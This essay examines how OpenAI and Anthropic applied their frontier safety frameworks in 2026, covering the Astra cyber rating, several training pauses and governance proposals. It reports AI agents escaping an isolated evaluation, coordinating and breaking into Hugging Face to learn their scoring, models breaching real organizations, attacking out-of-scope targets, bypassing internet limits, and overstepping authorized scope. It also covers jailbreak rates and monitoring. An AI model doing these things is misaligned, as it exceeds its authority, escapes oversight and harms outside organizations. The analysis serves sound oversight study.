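In August 2026, OpenAI had days rather than months to respond when evaluations of Astra, a model still in development, showed large gains in hacking ability. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

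On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had built a chain of attacks that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer. It had also combined flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it, starting from an ordinary user's account. The definition mentions "many" systems and these were only a few, so OpenAI could have disputed the rating, and it counts in the company's favor that it did not.

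In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated the model Critical. The halt clause therefore did not apply for even one day after the official rating, although the company had held back some work since early August. OpenAI controlled both when it issued the rating and how it described the safeguards required.

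Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's full hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, so OpenAI accepted some inconvenience to its customers.

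It is unclear whether the 2023 framework would have allowed this, because the safeguards would have had to lower the risk two levels, from critical to medium, and OpenAI no longer publishes that kind of rating. In OpenAI's own tests of ways to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about a 50 percent chance of getting past these refusals at least once. The true chance should be lower because other software also screens requests and watches for suspicious accounts, but OpenAI gave no combined figure.

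OpenAI also set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK government's AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests measured different behavior, so both results may be right, but a company that relies on its own test could easily become overconfident.

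Astra's uses soon grew as well. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's safety documentation covering "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Adding these agents didn't require a change to the model's capability rating. As with the freight company's agents, people gave an existing model more to do.

### What caused the pauses?

The incident that stopped the most work in the summer of 2026 involved agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation, not Astra. In July, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and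 that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organizations during badly configured evaluations.

The table separates the pauses by cause. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

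| What stopped | When | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Right after the break-in, resuming case by case | Incident |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Mainly the incident |
| OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | From 7 August | Preset threshold |
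| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Anthropic's external hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Incident |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models with tools | From late September | Incident |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, still on hold in mid-November | Failed internal tests |

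OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer's slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. *Path to Astra* ties the two-week pause more directly to the break-in. The partial pause of 7 August is therefore the clearest case of a threshold alone prompting a pause. It still matters, because OpenAI acted the day after deciding it couldn't rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof.

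Reports disagree about what caused the September pause. Press Trust of India traces it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press ties it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Neither report attributes the pause to a capability rating.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI enforced a requirement of its own but had not published a pass mark. The company had been asking for stronger evidence of good behavior since the summer, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI gave up a planned release of a finished product, which is some of the best evidence that safety rules still constrained the company.

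The framework had missed the July break-in for two reasons. First, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the strictest measures didn't apply. Second, many of the safeguards protected products but not research. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used in production at the time would have prevented the break-in, but the evaluation had run without them. The 2025 framework did require safeguards against misbehaving models in "large-scale internal deployment" once a model reached the High level in cybersecurity. It was unclear whether that requirement covered the evaluation, because 1,200 agents might seem large-scale but a test is arguably not a deployment. Altman described incomplete lines of this kind in disputes between states.

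When an incident triggers a rule, nobody has to estimate a capability, because the damage has already happened. The incident also embarrasses the company publicly, which makes it harder to continue as before. But a rule that takes effect only after the first incident is much less useful against irreversible harms.

### Competition and self-judging

| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | An amendment, made so late that it worked like an exception |
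| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | An abandonment of that line, carried out through an amendment |
| OpenAI rewrites its framework, April 2025 | An amendment that tightened the threshold and loosened the test for release |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Permitted by the rule, but OpenAI filled in the rule as it went |

Anthropic's change in February had the form of an amendment, since the company published the new text and gave reasons. But it removed the old line, because no level of danger would any longer require Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The amendment procedure also seems easy to use, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

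OpenAI's 2025 framework permits the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so Astra's release was not an exception in the usual sense. But OpenAI specified those safeguards in the same weeks that it wanted to release the model. If it had published the Critical standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared the company's actions with that standard.

Competition directly affected Anthropic, which cited it as a reason. Its effect on OpenAI is less visible. OpenAI did not invoke its rival clause when it announced Astra, and it accepted delays and extra costs that summer. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to find the safeguards sufficient, and it did not need any outsider to agree that they were.

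A company's verdict on its own safeguards is still some evidence of whether they are adequate. Suppose that half of all new models have adequate safeguards and that a neutral reviewer judges nine in ten models correctly. If that reviewer passes a model, there is a 90 percent chance that its safeguards are adequate. Now suppose a company wants to release its models, so it passes every model with adequate safeguards and 40 percent of the rest. If the company passes a model, the chance that its safeguards are adequate is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 percent. If it rejects a model, the safeguards are certainly inadequate.

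OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than its decision to release it, because holding it back went against the company's own interest. Similarly, the beneficiary in Cason and Mui's experiments was convincing because she announced that she would act against her own interest.

The law has begun to limit this freedom slightly. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing it. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate document explaining how its practices fit such laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). A company that ignores its published rules may therefore face a penalty, but it can still rewrite them if it gives a reason.

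### New limits since October

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a rewrite. The company does not appear to have published a new version by early December, but it has changed its practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed.

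OpenAI's most clear-cut new practice is training its frontier models without live internet access. Whether a training run can reach the internet is a yes-or-no question that an engineer can answer without a capability rating. The company has also become better at noticing a breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring flagged September's escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system, it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than September's real escape because the designers already knew what had happened in July.

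OpenAI justifies this practice by citing the current state of alignment research and internet security, so the company may relax it later. Outsiders still can't inspect the training runs. OpenAI's own advisory group "may" review the company's decisions, but the company doesn't need the group's approval.

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's latest pause, a delay in pre-training its next flagship model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the work will start in January instead of November, and that Amodei denied that any safety incident had caused the delay. The company had decided to require better alignment and security before starting, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied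 by January. It had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

No preset threshold or incident prompted this pause, so Anthropic was using the discretion it had kept for itself in February. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Smaller research continued, which recovers some of the lost time. OpenAI was also holding back a model, which may have reduced the disadvantage of waiting.

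The delay suggests that Anthropic could stop without the pledge, at least for six weeks. But without one, nobody outside the company knew beforehand that a pause was due, and nobody can say in January whether it ended too soon, because Anthropic has not published the level of safety it is waiting for.

Both companies now want rules that bind their competitors too. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory audits and for independent assessors who would work inside each company with the same access as employees. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want common standards under which any company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set limit. They said OpenAI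 had to decide on its own pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI's position was close to that of a group in Weingast's game that cannot tell whether the other group will join it.

The proposed limits would be adjustable, and OpenAI left open how they would be enforced. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Because perplexity is a number, two people could agree on whether a model had passed the limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could make its model much more capable without getting any closer to the limit. The figures OpenAI has published also come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.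 A shared limit would require an independent body to test every company's models on the same text and keep that text secret so nobody could train on it.
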